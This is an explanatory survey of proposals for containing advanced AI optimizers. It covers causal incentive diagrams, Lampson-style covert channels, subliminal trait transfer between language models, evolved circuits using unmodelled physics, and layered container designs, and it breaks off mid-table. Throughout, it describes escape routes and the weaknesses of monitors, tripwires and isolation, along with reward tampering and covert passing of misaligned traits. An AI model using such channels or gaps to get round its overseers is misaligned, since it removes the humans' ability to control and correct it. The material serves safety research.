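# Containing advanced optimizers with physical and causal boundaries: what the proposals assume and where they fail

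## What containment by a boundary means

In research on the safety of artificial intelligence, containment means limiting what a system can affect, whatever its goals are. The idea arose partly because developers learn about a new system's abilities and goals mainly by running tests on it, and those tests may be dangerous. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) point out in *The AGI Containment Problem* that if the system is capable enough, even the tests to find out whether testing is safe may be unsafe. A container lets the tests go ahead. Some proposals would also keep the system behind a boundary while people use it for work. The boundary is the set of places where influence can pass between the system and the rest of the world. It may be a shielded room, a screen that shows only text, or a reward scheme under which nothing outside affects the system's score.

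### Optimizers and the pull toward influence

The proposals are about optimizers. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because its designer did the searching. Behavior alone is therefore not enough to determine whether something is an optimizer. A program that compares plans and picks the best one is an optimizer, while an image classifier generally isn't, even though the training process that produced it was a search.

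Training can also produce a network that runs a search of its own, and the objective of that search may differ from the one the designers used in training. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. Its objective may be to reach doors or to reach red things, and it would behave the same in those mazes either way. This matters because several containment designs depend on knowing exactly what the machine maximizes.

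An optimizer with a mundane objective may still try to get past its boundary. The usual explanation is instrumental convergence, the idea that certain intermediate goals help with almost any final goal. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, gives the standard examples: an agent that no longer exists cannot fetch coffee, and resources and information help with nearly every goal. Most of these intermediate goals are forms of power.

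Babcock and colleagues describe an agent trained to get a high score in Super Mario Brothers and given no goal concerning the outside world. The agent explores the game thoroughly, including its bugs. Human players have already found bugs that let them run arbitrary code inside the game, which makes it possible to set the score to 2³¹ − 1, the largest number its four-byte field will hold. If the software around the game copies that score into a larger field before passing it to the agent, the agent could get a much higher score by breaking out of the simulated console and running code on the host computer. From there it might discover the internet and other Mario games whose low scores it could raise.

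Philosophers disagree about how much follows. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the claim that power would help with many goals from the claim that agents will pursue it. Money would serve many of Thorstad's own goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank to get it, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too. Arguments for catastrophe need the still stronger claim that agents will pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, and Thorstad finds that neither the leading informal argument nor the mathematical theorems establish it. Tarsney, who is more sympathetic, represents ignorance about an agent's goals by drawing them at random, with no outcome favored in advance, and finds that power is a convergent goal. But the prediction is often weak, because in many situations nobody can rank the agent's options by power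 without knowing what it wants. It is stronger for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

Containment does not require the strong claim to be true. In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017), Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy treat the thesis as a starting point for a threat model and say it may serve as an upper bound on the difficulty of the problem even if it is false. Thorstad's doubts are more relevant to how much to invest in a container than to how to build one.

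### Three strategies, and a muddled vocabulary

One way to deal with such a machine is to change its goals. The 2017 guidelines name two versions: value learning, in which the machine learns what people value and furthers it, and corrigibility, in which the machine helps its makers find and fix its faults, or at least does not resist them. Babcock and colleagues expect the lasting solution to come from this work on goals and regard containment as a tool for testing along the way. A second strategy is to leave the goals alone and seal the machine off completely. A third is to let some things cross the boundary and to argue that whatever crosses cannot do harm.

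Older writers use "boxing" for both the complete seal and the guarded opening. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading group's guide to Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, describes boxing as minimizing interaction between the machine and the outside world, which covers both. The guide lists boxing among methods of capability control, which limit what a machine can do, as opposed to motivation selection, which concerns what it aims at. It also lists incentive methods, as a separate kind of capability control, which arrange the machine's surroundings so that cooperation serves its own objective. A design that lets answers out of a room but ensures that the machine gains nothing from events outside draws on both boxing and incentive methods.

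Other sources define these terms differently. The 2017 guidelines treat boxing, containment and confinement as synonyms. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, reserve "confinement" for restrictions built into the machine's own hardware or software, and use "containment" for a wider class that also includes other AI systems that keep the machine in check. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) includes both physical restriction and control over the exchange of information in confinement. *Stovepiping and Malicious Software* (2018) had already called the terminology underdeveloped and not yet precise enough for practical use.

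"Topological containment" is a convenient name, though not an established term, for designs whose safety depends on which causal paths exist rather than on how strong a wall is. A subway map is topological in a similar sense, since it shows which stations connect and leaves out most other details.

A topological boundary is a pattern of causal connections. A physical boundary is made of matter or hardware, such as a shielded room or a disconnected cable. According to a discussion of Bostrom's book published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a processor could generate radio waves by moving electrons around inside itself, so even a machine without robot arms may need a Faraday cage, an enclosure of conducting material that blocks the waves. An interface is the part of the boundary through which the designers permit traffic. Designers who rely on one have to specify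 what messages it permits, such as free text, a number, or a choice from a short list. Most real proposals combine these. A room with a text screen has walls and an interface, and whether it also has a topological boundary depends on what determines the machine's reward.

### Thicker walls and missing arrows

A causal graph makes that last distinction exact. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a burglar alarm. A burglar or a small earthquake can set off the alarm, and the alarm affects whether the security company calls. Each of these is a node in the graph, and arrows run from each cause to its direct effects without ever forming a loop. Intervening on a node, for example by disconnecting the alarm, affects what lies downstream (the call) but nothing upstream (the burglar). The graph doesn't include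 probabilities, such as the chance that the alarm rings when a burglar enters. A causal model consists of the graph and these probabilities together.

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, draw such a graph for a machine in a sealed room. A simplified version needs four nodes: the machine's action, the state of the room, the outside world, and the reward, meaning the score that the machine maximizes. Without precautions, the arrows run like this:

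- action → room → reward
- room → outside world → reward

The upper line shows the intended route. The machine displays an answer in the room, and an operator, the person who reads its output and can act on it, enters a score. The lower line shows the problematic route, in which output from the room affects people and computers outside, and these can affect the score, for instance by taking over the equipment that delivers it.

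In an invented example, honest work earns 8 points, while an attempt to seize control of the reward from outside earns 10 if it succeeds and 7 if it fails, because the attempt uses up time. If the probability of success is p, the attempt earns 10p + 7(1 − p), or 7 + 3p, on average, which is more than honest work earns whenever p is above one third. A thicker wall lowers p. This changes the probabilities attached to the arrow from the room to the outside world but doesn't remove the arrow. The design is therefore safe only while p stays low, and p depends on how good the machine is at finding cracks. If a failed attempt still earned 8, any chance of success would make the attempt worth more on average than honest work.

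If the wall stays thin but there is no arrow from the outside world to the reward, an escape attempt earns 7 points whether or not it succeeds, because nothing outside can affect the score. Honest work then earns more, even if escape is certain to succeed.

In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) prove the general result for a single decision, which can be the choice of an entire policy. They say the machine has an instrumental control incentive on a variable X, meaning an incentive to use X as a tool, if two quantities differ under every optimal policy. The first is the ordinary expected score. The second is the expected score if X took the value it would have under a different decision, while the machine's actual decision stayed the same. They prove that a graph permits such an incentive if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to the score.

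If no path leads from the decision to X, the decision can't change X, and if no path leads from X to the score, changing X doesn't change the score. In either case the two quantities are equal, whatever the probabilities are, which proves half of the result. The other half shows only that when the path is complete, some set of probabilities produces the incentive, and the actual probabilities might not.

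The same paper gives an example without a physical boundary. A recommendation system is rewarded for clicks. The posts it shows can change the user's opinions, which affect what the user clicks, so the system can increase its reward by showing posts that stir up strong emotions. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the system for the clicks that a separately trained model of the user predicts. The system then gains no reward from shifting the real user's opinions, but it is still rewarded for choosing posts the user would like. This works only if the model predicts what the original user would click, without including the effect of earlier posts.

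All three strategies can be shown on the four-node graph. Changing the machine's goals changes what it maximizes at the end of the paths. A complete seal removes the arrow from the room to the outside world. The topological approach cuts the arrow from the outside world back to the reward, and its attraction is that the machine's answers can still reach people. But this cut removes only a motive to interfere. An action chosen for its score inside the room can still do damage outside as a side effect, and the theorem does not cover side effects. In the numerical example, a machine that lost nothing for failed attempts would now earn 8 points whether or not it interfered, so it would have no reason to prefer either.

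### Four assumptions behind every design

A diagram is a claim about a machine and a building, and the claim can be wrong. Four assumptions carry the weight.

The first concerns what the machine can observe. Some designs depend on the machine not knowing about certain things, such as tripwires, which are automatic checks that shut the system down when it misbehaves. It is hard to guarantee that a capable reasoner will stay ignorant. Cohen and colleagues expect that a sufficiently advanced agent in their sealed room would infer that an outside world exists without observing it, and their design does not depend on keeping this secret.

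What the machine can influence is a separate question, and designers usually list too few channels. Butler Lampson described this problem for ordinary computer programs in 1973. The 2016 containment paper says a container should stop a machine from communicating through radio interference, reading deleted files from a disk's free space, and storing information that persists from one test to the next. A designer could easily leave the arrow for any of these off the graph. The 2021 incentives paper acknowledges that its method requires the causal relationships to be known, but adds that many of them follow directly from design choices. That holds for the rule that computes a reward, but much less for the physics of a processor.

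The four-node graph puts the reward at the end of the paths, which assumes that the machine maximizes that reward. A trained network that has acquired some other objective, like the maze agent drawn to red things, may have a use for the outside world that the graph does not show. The machine also acts on its own model of the world, so containment requires that an arrow missing in reality be missing from that model too. Cohen and colleagues note that "nice" properties of a diagram do not immediately imply that the agent behaves nicely.

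The last element is the trusted base, the parts that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. The safety proof for the sealed room assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer. Many proposals assume much more. *Aligning Artificial Superintelligence via a Multi-Box Protocol* (2025) proposes running many isolated superintelligences at once. It acknowledges that this raises the risk of at least one escape, but leaves the construction of the boxes, including their defenses against leaks, out of scope. There is little reason to trust existing software this much. Babcock and colleagues searched a public database of security flaws for their 2017 guidelines and found that every major sandboxing and virtualization product they checked had a critical vulnerability discovered within the previous two years. Disconnecting the machine from the internet helps prevent escape, but it does not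 protect the test records or the hardware if the machine can alter them.

### The price of isolation

Stronger boundaries make a machine harder to develop and less useful for its intended work. In their 2016 paper, Babcock and colleagues sort containment into three grades by what it demands of developers. Light measures take about as much effort as adopting a software library, medium ones noticeably compromise performance or ease of development, and heavy ones severely hinder the system's development or use. Restricting a machine to a small number of multiple-choice answers is a heavy measure. They think it would stop the machine from persuading people to release it, but would also "severely hamper" its usefulness. Too much inconvenience can also weaken security, since a researcher who runs into a limitation may break something critical to security to get around it. The reading guide to Bostrom's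 book adds that a tightly controlled system may lose ground to an uncontrolled one built by somebody less careful.

Better engineering can reduce these drawbacks but not eliminate them. A machine whose output changed nothing outside its room would be safe but useless. If it proposes a drug, the proposal is useful because a chemist may make the drug and a patient may take it, which makes both people part of a causal path that starts at the machine's action. An oracle, a machine permitted only to answer questions, narrows that path to a few lines of text that somebody still has to read.

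## The confined program: which channels a boundary has to close

Designers choose what text an oracle may show, but the computer also gives off information in other ways, such as through the time it takes to answer or the load it puts on a shared disk. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) described this problem decades before anyone proposed to confine an AI. In its example, one program, the customer, gives confidential data to another, the service, which somebody else wrote and owns. The operating system can already keep the service away from the customer's other files, but the service needs its input and may pass it on to its owner.

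When a service does its job badly, the customer can use the wrong answers to claim compensation, but a leak usually leaves no sign. Lampson wanted a way to confine any program so that it could send information only to its caller. The confined program need not work properly, and the system may trap it if it tries to escape.

### Lampson's leaks and rules

Lampson gives six examples of how a service can leak data, plus one numbered zero, in which a service with memory keeps the data until its owner next calls it. The first three of the six use ordinary facilities. The service can write a permanent file in its owner's directory, write a temporary file that the owner reads before it disappears, or send a message to the owner's program.

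The fourth example is the bill. The owner has to receive a copy, so a service could encode data in the amount it charges. A strict format for bills reduces this to a few bits or tens of bits. The fifth involves file locks. Some systems prevent one program from writing a file while another is reading it, so a program can find out whether somebody else has the file open. A service can therefore leak data just by reading files. In the sixth, the service varies its load on the computer, and another program detects the changes in speed.

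The examples fall into three kinds of channel. A storage channel is anything the operating system keeps that the service can change and an outside program can read, which covers the files, messages and locks. A legitimate channel is an output the service is supposed to produce, such as the bill. Covert channels, such as the load on the system, were never meant to carry information.

Lampson's first rule bars a confined program from keeping information between calls. *Total isolation* then forbids it to call any other program. That would be enough, but it is impractical because programs depend on the operating system for input and output. A milder rule, *transitivity*, lets a confined program call another program that is trusted or also confined. Nobody can confine the operating system itself, so the customer has to include it in the trusted base.

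A trustworthy operating system has to block every channel, so its designers need a list of them. Lampson expected the list to be surprisingly long, though finite, and thought there was unlikely to be a rigorous way to complete it "in any system of even moderate complexity". One difficulty is that designers have no record of the parts of a system that can store information by accident. The file locks, for example, exist to protect files from corruption, and few people would think of them as a place to keep data. Lampson listed the channels he could think of and treated the list as complete only for the sake of argument.

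Later methods made the search for channels more orderly. *Information Flow, Confinement & Covert Channels*, a set of Purdue lecture slides, describes a matrix devised by Richard Kemmerer. It has a row for each shared resource and a column for each operation, and the entries record which operations read or modify which resource. A channel may exist wherever a program with access to secrets can modify a resource that a program with less access can read. The method misses channels that use a resource nobody thought to list.

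For legitimate and covert channels, Lampson proposed *masking*, in which the caller rather than the service determines what goes into them. For the bill, the caller works out the price from published rates, as with a purchase order, and the service's owner may refuse the job. For system load, the caller specifies a pattern and the operating system imposes it, slowing the program down or adding pointless disk accesses where necessary, which Lampson called *enforcement*. An observer then sees only the load that the caller chose. Because enforcement may add a lot of overhead, Lampson also mentioned the option of tolerating some leakage and limiting its rate, which adds less.

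### What it costs to close them

In *A Comment on the Confinement Problem* (1975), Steven Lipner considered how hard it would be to close these channels. According to the Purdue slides' summary, existing access rules against writing secret data to less secret places could handle storage channels once designers had identified every object that can hold data, which is difficult but possible. Timing channels were harder to close. Lipner considered giving each program a virtual clock that would depend only on its own activity, so that it couldn't notice delays caused by other programs. But the people using the system also have a sense of time, which no operating system controls.

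Lipner concluded that designers can close the storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency, whereas "closing the covert channel seems to impose a direct and unreasonable performance penalty" (quoted in Hook, *Confinement*, 2007). Lipner added that closing that channel might be impossible wherever programs share physical resources.

Timing channels can be fast and reliable enough to leak text. According to a recollection on Multicians, a website about the Multics time-sharing system, an engineer assured a colleague, Bob Mullen, in about 1976 that such channels were too slow and noisy to matter. A few days later Mullen demonstrated two programs that communicated only through delays on a large shared machine at MIT under average load. A phrase typed into one came out of the other a few seconds later at teletype speed, with an occasional X in place of a lost letter. The engineer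 concluded that any resource that programs share dynamically is a channel. To close just the processor-load channel, the system would have had to reserve processor time for secret work and leave the processor idle whenever that work didn't need it.

Reliability can conflict with confinement too. *Covert Channels* (Moskowitz and Kang, 1994) discusses a payroll database in which a less secret program sends a request to a more secret one. An acknowledgement would confirm that the request arrived, but the more secret program could leak information by varying when it sends one. Removing the acknowledgement closes the channel, but then the less secret program has no confirmation and may reset the hours worked before anyone has calculated the pay. Moskowitz and Kang expect that many practical high-security systems will never be entirely free of covert channels.

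### How much a noisy channel carries

If some channels have to stay open, their speed matters. The standard measure is capacity, the highest rate at which information can pass through a channel with as few errors as desired. Moskowitz and Kang give the usual definition, which compares the receiver's uncertainty about the signal before and after reading it:

capacity per use = maximum of [H(X) − H(X | Y)]

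Here X is what the sender puts in and Y is what the receiver reads. H(X) is the uncertainty about X, in bits, and H(X | Y) is the uncertainty left once Y is known. The maximum is over all the frequencies with which the sender might use each signal.

Suppose that the signal has two values, for example a slow response and a fast one, and that the receiver misreads either value 45% of the time. This is barely better than tossing a coin. If the sender uses both values equally often, the receiver starts with exactly one bit of uncertainty. After a reading, what remains is

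H(0.45) = −0.45 log₂ 0.45 − 0.55 log₂ 0.55 ≈ 0.9928 bits

so each use carries 1 − 0.9928, or about 0.0072 bits. At 1,000 uses a second this makes about 7.2 bits a second. Over the 86,400 seconds of a day it comes to some 624,000 bits, or 78 kilobytes, which is enough for more than 10,000 words of English.

Even such a poor signal can carry information reliably, because errors average out. If the sender repeats one bit 1,001 times, the receiver can expect about 551 correct readings, and a majority vote will be wrong less than once in a thousand attempts. This delivers roughly one reliable bit a second. By the capacity formula, better codes can reach about seven times that rate.

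| Misread | Uses per second | Bits per second | Bytes per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 1,000 | 7.2 | 78,000 |
| 49.5% | 1,000 | 0.072 | 780 |
| 45% | 1 | 0.0072 | 78 |

More noise helps, since bringing the error rate ten times closer to 50% cuts the capacity by a factor of a hundred. But capacity reaches zero only at exactly 50%, when the reading doesn't depend on the signal at all. To stop the leak completely, designers have to remove that dependence. Otherwise they can slow the channel down, which reduces the leak in proportion.

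Whether a slow channel is safe depends on what there is to steal. A 256-bit encryption key would take at least about half a minute to leak through the channel in the table's first row, and about ten hours through the one in its last. Moskowitz and Kang show that even a channel with zero capacity can leak a short message. In their example, the first bit takes one unit of time to send, the second takes two, the third four, and so on. Sending n bits takes 2ⁿ − 1 units, so the average rate n/(2ⁿ − 1) falls toward zero as the message grows, and the capacity is zero. Yet a four-bit message gets through without error in 15 units. They therefore propose that designers also specify the length, accuracy and speed of the short messages they will tolerate.

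### When the program does its own searching

Roman Yampolskiy applied Lampson's problem to AI in *Leakproofing the Singularity Artificial Intelligence Confinement Problem* (2012). The title refers to the philosopher David Chalmers's problem of "leakproofing" the singularity, the hypothetical point at which machines become far more intelligent than people. The paper defines an AI confinement problem and proposes a protocol that might delay harm while people benefit from the machine. In *The AI containment problem*, published by the Institute of Art and Ideas, Yampolskiy calls secure long-term confinement unlikely and hopes only that the protocol will give researchers a little more time. His example of a covert channel is a machine that signals with its processor's cooling fan. Shielding can stop some physical leaks of this kind.

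Lampson's dishonest service contains a leak that its author planned in advance. An optimizer with an incentive to influence the outside world could search for channels on its particular machine while it runs. One channel missing from the designers' list is enough, so Lampson's doubt that the list could ever be completed matters more here than it did in 1973.

The covert channels in Lampson's note all have an accomplice at the other end who knows the code. A confined AI may have no accomplice, and a fan that speeds up and slows down means nothing to a person who isn't listening for a message. The most likely receiver is the operator, who reads the machine's output anyway. The 2017 guidelines by Babcock and colleagues accordingly say a container must withstand social engineering (the manipulation of people) as well as information leaks and attacks from inside.

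Lampson's definition allows the service to tell its caller anything, since the caller supplied the data and returning it does no harm. In AI containment, by contrast, the answer itself needs guarding because it may influence the person who asked. Masking doesn't help, because although a customer can calculate a bill beforehand, anyone who could calculate the answer beforehand wouldn't need the machine. Designers can limit answers to a few bits, or inspect them and let only harmless ones through, but inspection works only if whatever makes an answer harmful is visible in it.

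### Hidden traits in permitted output

Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that one language model can acquire a trait from another model's output even when the output has no apparent connection with the trait. They called this subliminal learning. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría repeated the central experiment and extended it in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026).

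Researchers instructed a "teacher" model to love a particular animal or public figure and then had it continue sequences of numbers. A filter discarded every reply that contained anything except correctly formatted numbers. They then trained a "student", a copy of the same model without the instruction, on 10,000 of the remaining replies. They trained a control student on numbers from a copy that had not been given the instruction. They then asked both students neutral questions about their preferences.

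With the openly available model Qwen2.5-7B, the control student mentioned Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its replies, while the student whose teacher favored Trump mentioned him in about 78%. Results for other targets varied widely. Qwen students became less likely to name dogs, elephants and tigers after training on numbers meant to promote those animals, and another model, Ministral, showed almost no effect for any target.

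Inspection would probably have missed the signal. A simple statistical classifier, trained to separate the teacher's numbers from the control numbers, scored 0.53, where guessing scores 0.50. The effect became stronger when Van der Weijden and colleagues cut the numbers from three digits to two and then to one, with the panda as the only exception. They had expected a smaller range of numbers to weaken it by leaving less room for a hidden signal. The result is less surprising given that ten thousand replies of up to ten single digits can still hold some 330,000 bits.

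More worrying traits can pass in the same way. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, used a teacher with malicious instructions and found that 29.55% of the student's valid answers to ordinary questions were misaligned. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, modified a teacher so that it cheated in a chess environment where cheating was the only way to win. Students trained only on its number sequences tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

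In the chess experiment, however, the student learned from the probabilities that the teacher assigned to each possible next piece of text, a much richer output than the numbers alone. Dubiński and colleagues also taught a teacher an arbitrary mathematical function and trained students on its unrelated writing. A student with access to the probabilities could account for 38% of the variation in the function's results. A student given only the text learned the format of the answers but nothing useful about their values. In another test, they gave a teacher the hidden habit of answering in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Students picked up this habit from plain numbers at a rate of up to 17%, but they needed 50 times as many examples as students given the probabilities. A developer who publishes a confined model's probabilities along with its text therefore opens a wider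 channel than one who publishes only the text.

#### The shared base model

In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, the trait passed only when teacher and student came from the same base model, the shared model from which developers make specialized versions. The mathematics of training gives a reason to expect this. Let the vector d be the small difference between the teacher's weights and the student's. If J is the matrix that describes how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about Jd. A small training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights in the direction JᵀJd. The dot product of this direction with d is |Jd|², which is never negative, so imitation on any subject, even random numbers, tends to move the student toward the teacher as a whole. *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*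 (2026) describes the shared starting point as a common coordinate system. If the two models started from different weights, the weight at a given position has a different role in each, and the argument no longer applies.

Several later experiments also showed little or no transfer between model families. Dubiński and colleagues trained Nemotron on text written by a Qwen teacher, a model from another family, that had become good at counting letters. Nemotron's accuracy on the task was 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for the control student. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that preferences for cats, dogs or tigers did not transfer between Qwen and another model, OLMo, in either direction.

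Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, show that subliminal learning doesn't strictly require the teacher and student to share a base model. They did thousands of training runs, mostly on small models from the Pythia family, and counted the students that preferred the target animal more strongly than every control student did. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students passed this test, with a median gain of 35.3 percentage points. When the models had different starting weights and had seen their training data in a different order, 19% still passed, far more than chance would produce, but their median gain was only 0.8 points. When students learned from the teacher's probabilities instead of its sampled numbers, same-model pairs had no consistent advantage. Using a different base model therefore helps prevent leaks through sampled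 numbers but doesn't guarantee against them, and it offers much less protection when the student learns from the teacher's probabilities.

Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute it to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of training that adds a small set of new weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. In their best run with Qwen's default instructions, mentions of wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%. When they removed those instructions before asking the questions, the same student mentioned wolves only about 13% of the time. When they trained all the weights, the effect vanished. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, also found that the effect is usually absent when all the weights are trained, but that other constraints on training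 can bring it back. Tang and colleagues observed it even when training all the weights, so ordinary full training isn't a dependable defense.

These teachers passed on their traits through ordinary text generation, which suggests that a legitimate channel can carry more than its designers intended even without an adversary. The traits only reach a model that trains on the output, and a person who reads the same numbers learns nothing about wolves. A confined machine therefore poses this danger when a laboratory uses its answers as training data, especially for a model derived from the same base model.

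Defenses during training look promising but have gaps. Liu and colleagues cut misaligned answers from 29.55% to 6.45% by penalizing the student for drifting toward the malicious trait, but they had to know which trait to look for. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) presents a method that does not require this knowledge. However, its experiments cover only one model, and the method assumes that the teacher shows the trait consistently across tasks. A habit that appears only after a trigger, like the switch to French, would not meet that assumption.

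## Physical isolation: shielding, separate hardware and unmodelled physics

An ordinary description of a computer system includes file locks and processor load, two of Lampson's channels, but leaves out properties of the electronic circuits such as stray capacitance, heat and radio emissions. Two experiments in automatic circuit design produced circuits that depended on properties of this kind, although nobody had planned it.

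### Circuits that used more than their wiring

In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, Adrian Thompson (1997) wanted a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by outputting a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. It had to fit into a 10-by-10 grid of cells in the corner of a reprogrammable chip. Each cell performs a simple logical function and exchanges signals with its four neighbors, and 1,800 bits in the chip's memory set the functions and connections. The task was difficult because a signal passes through a cell in a few nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a millisecond, and the circuit had no clock or external component to measure time with.

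The designs came from a genetic algorithm, a search procedure that repeatedly copies the better candidates with random changes. It started with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits. For each string, a computer configured the real chip, played ten half-second bursts of the two tones in random order, and scored the circuit by how much its average output voltage differed between the tones. The best string went into the next generation unchanged, and the other 49 came from recombining and mutating high-ranking strings. The best of the first 50 circuits put out a constant 5 volts. By about generation 4,100, the best circuit worked without visible errors. The run of 5,000 generations, or 250,000 trials, took two to three weeks.

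Thompson then worked out which cells the circuit needed. About half had no path through the wiring to the output. A program also tried fixing cells at constant values and kept each change that left the performance intact. By Thompson's count, the working circuit used only 32 cells. But fixing certain cells that had no path to the output also made the circuit worse. For some the effect was slight, such as a few stray pulses, but fixing one of them severely degraded the circuit. Thompson suggested that these cells affected their neighbors through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling. A causal graph drawn from the wiring diagram would have shown no path from them to the output.

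The circuit also depended on its surroundings. It worked perfectly over the 10-degree temperature range that occurred during the search, but a 60-watt light bulb beside the chip, or open windows on a cool evening, caused occasional errors. When Thompson loaded the same design into another part of the chip, its score fell by about 7%.

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes how Layzell used a genetic algorithm to search for a circuit that would oscillate at 25 kHz. The algorithm could connect ten transistors through a board of programmable switches, but it had none of the capacitors that normally set the frequency. Random networks of transistors almost never oscillate, so Layzell also rewarded a large output signal, even if it was noise. Ten of 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1% of the target.

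Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They seem to have amplified radio signals from nearby computers, and these signals stayed steady enough during the two-millisecond measurement to earn a good score. Metal tracks on the circuit board, connected to an open switch, served as the antenna. In earlier experiments, circuits had used the oscilloscope that was measuring them as a path to ground, and they failed when it was unplugged. Some of the oscillators stopped when somebody disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby workbench, despite extensive filtering of the power supply.

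Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could not have produced the radio, because a simulation contains only the influences its programmer thought relevant. A causal graph likewise contains only the influences its designers thought relevant, so the boundary they draw in it may differ from the real one.

The experiments are weaker evidence that a machine could escape. Neither search had a goal outside its task or any memory beyond the current set of designs. The unplanned influences traveled only between neighboring cells or across a laboratory, and the radio received signals but did not send any. Both searches relied on constant feedback from real hardware. A confined machine that tried to signal by trial and error would need feedback on whether its signals had arrived, and a good container would block that feedback. But a machine that understood electronics could predict what its circuits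 would emit, and might need few trials or none.

### Six requirements for a container

Babcock and colleagues list six requirements for a container. The first is that it should block unintended channels. It should also protect logs from the machine and have tripwires that the machine cannot remove or inspect in detail. Developers should be able to repeat any test exactly, so all randomness has to come from a recorded starting number. They should be able to restore the hardware to a clean state afterward, so the machine must never be able to rewrite firmware, the low-level software inside devices. Finally, tests that share hardware must not be able to communicate with each other.

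The first requirement is hard to meet on ordinary computers. Shielding against a processor's radio emissions exists, but Babcock and colleagues note that it is uncommon outside the military. A program can also damage its container from within through an attack called RowHammer, in which it accesses some rows of memory so often that bits flip in neighboring rows it has no permission to change. As in Thompson's chip, one part of the hardware affects another without a connection designed for that purpose.

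Because any component may have a flaw, the proposed design has several layers of protection, with detectors in the outer layers where the machine would have trouble finding them. The design still depends on the developers, who decide what the machine may communicate and with whom. Tripwires stop the machine automatically, and alerts let the developers shut it down themselves. An accessible off switch adds almost no burden, but disconnecting a data center from outside networks adds a considerable one.

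### A box modelled on a nuclear plant

Turchin (2021), in *Catching Treacherous Turn*, takes the idea of layers from nuclear power. The physics of a reactor's core limits the chain reaction, emergency rods drop into it when detectors register too many neutrons, and a concrete building and an exclusion zone surround it. Turchin's scheme has four corresponding levels:

1. The machine's own design limits what it can do.
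2. Monitors stop it at the first sign of a "treacherous turn", Bostrom's term for the point at which a machine begins to work against its owners.
3. Isolation keeps it from affecting the outside world.
4. Emergency measures try to stop a machine that has already escaped.

Turchin expects little of the third level. If the walls are needed, the earlier levels have probably failed, and the walls might then have about a 10% chance of stopping a hostile machine.

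Every use of the machine carries some risk, so Turchin would also limit the number of uses. If each question independently has a probability q of causing a catastrophe, the chance of getting through n questions safely is (1 − q)ⁿ. With q at 1 in 10,000, that chance is about 90% for 1,000 questions and 37% for 10,000. The limit therefore suits a machine that people consult about a few very hard problems, but not a self-driving car, which makes billions of decisions.

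Similar arithmetic makes layers look very effective, but it also assumes that they fail independently. Under that assumption, four layers that each fail one time in ten would all fail together only one time in 10,000, and thirty poor measures, each with a 90% chance of failure, would all fail only about 4% of the time. Turchin notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, has objected to multiplying probabilities in this way, and suggests as a reason that a sufficiently capable agent may get through every stage or find a route around them all.

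Suppose there is a 5% chance that the machine is this capable. The chance that all four layers fail is then slightly more than 5%, about 500 times the original figure, and adding a fifth layer of the same kind would hardly change it. Layers can also fail together without an adversary. Turchin points out that the spent fuel pools at Fukushima were inside the reactor buildings, so the meltdown affected them too. The safety record of nuclear plants is still an optimistic guide to how well layers would contain an optimizer, which, unlike nuclear fuel, can look for weak points.

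In Turchin's scheme, triggers stop the machine automatically, and only its human owners can restart it. Turchin also suggests a power switch that turns the machine off unless a person confirms, perhaps once an hour, that it may continue. No single operator may release the machine. The scheme has many components that must be trusted, because simpler AI programs have to monitor both the machine and its operators. Monitoring also works best if the machine's reasoning is readable, and Turchin concedes that most neural networks don't meet this condition.

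The complete system might require thousands of people to work for years and cost billions of dollars. A very well isolated machine might be useful only for abstract mathematics. Turchin thinks the scheme could contain a machine of roughly human ability, but not a superintelligent one.

### Guillotine: separate processors and mechanical cut-offs

*Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) proposes building the isolation into the hardware. Data centers commonly use a hypervisor, software that separates programs running on the same computer and controls their access to its devices. The hypervisor usually runs on the same processor cores as those programs, and information can leak between them through traces in shared caches. Guillotine runs the AI model and the hypervisor on different cores with different memories. The model's cores have no electrical pathway, or bus, to the hypervisor's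 memory, but the hypervisor's cores can pause the model, read and change its memory, or turn off its power. To use a network or a disk, the model leaves a request in a shared area of memory, and the hypervisor decides whether to carry it out.

Leaving out a shared bus removes an arrow from the causal graph and closes many known leaks. But stray cells in Thompson's circuit affected its output without being connected to it, and two sets of cores in one machine can affect each other through heat or the power supply even with separate buses.

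Guillotine has six levels of isolation:

| Level | What happens to the model |
|---|---|
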